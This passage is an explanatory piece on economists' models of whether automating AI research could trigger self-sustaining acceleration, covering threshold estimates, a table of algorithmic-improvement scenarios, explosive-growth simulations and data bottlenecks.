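Other weaknesses could make the 9% figure too low. It is an average, and AI has probably become more useful to researchers with each recent point. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, the rate over those points would have been 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

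The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper collects several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the table shows the threshold each implies if the other figures stay the same.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Increase in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
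| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% would already be enough. That estimate counts improvements at every stage of training, while the figure of 3 covers only pretraining. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore more useful for organizing future measurements than as evidence that progress isn't accelerating on its own.

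Other economists' models produce faster growth under different assumptions. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also count the AI revenue that companies reinvest in research (*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, 2026). In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors produce explosive growth within six years. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts something closer to steady progress, because more agents and more compute bring more repetition and wasted work.

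Data could weaken the feedback in Cunningham and colleagues' model at two points. A shortage could reduce the gains in AI ability from better algorithms, or AI systems could speed up only some parts of research. Suppose training involves two processes with equal costs, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and it can't fall much further until the other process improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists say that the evidence for these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

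Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the abilities that improve AI from those that matter to the wider economy. AI systems could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where they can check their own work, while a lack of data held back their progress in other fields. The researchers consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one. It would still spread to other fields if it produced a much more efficient way for AI to learn.
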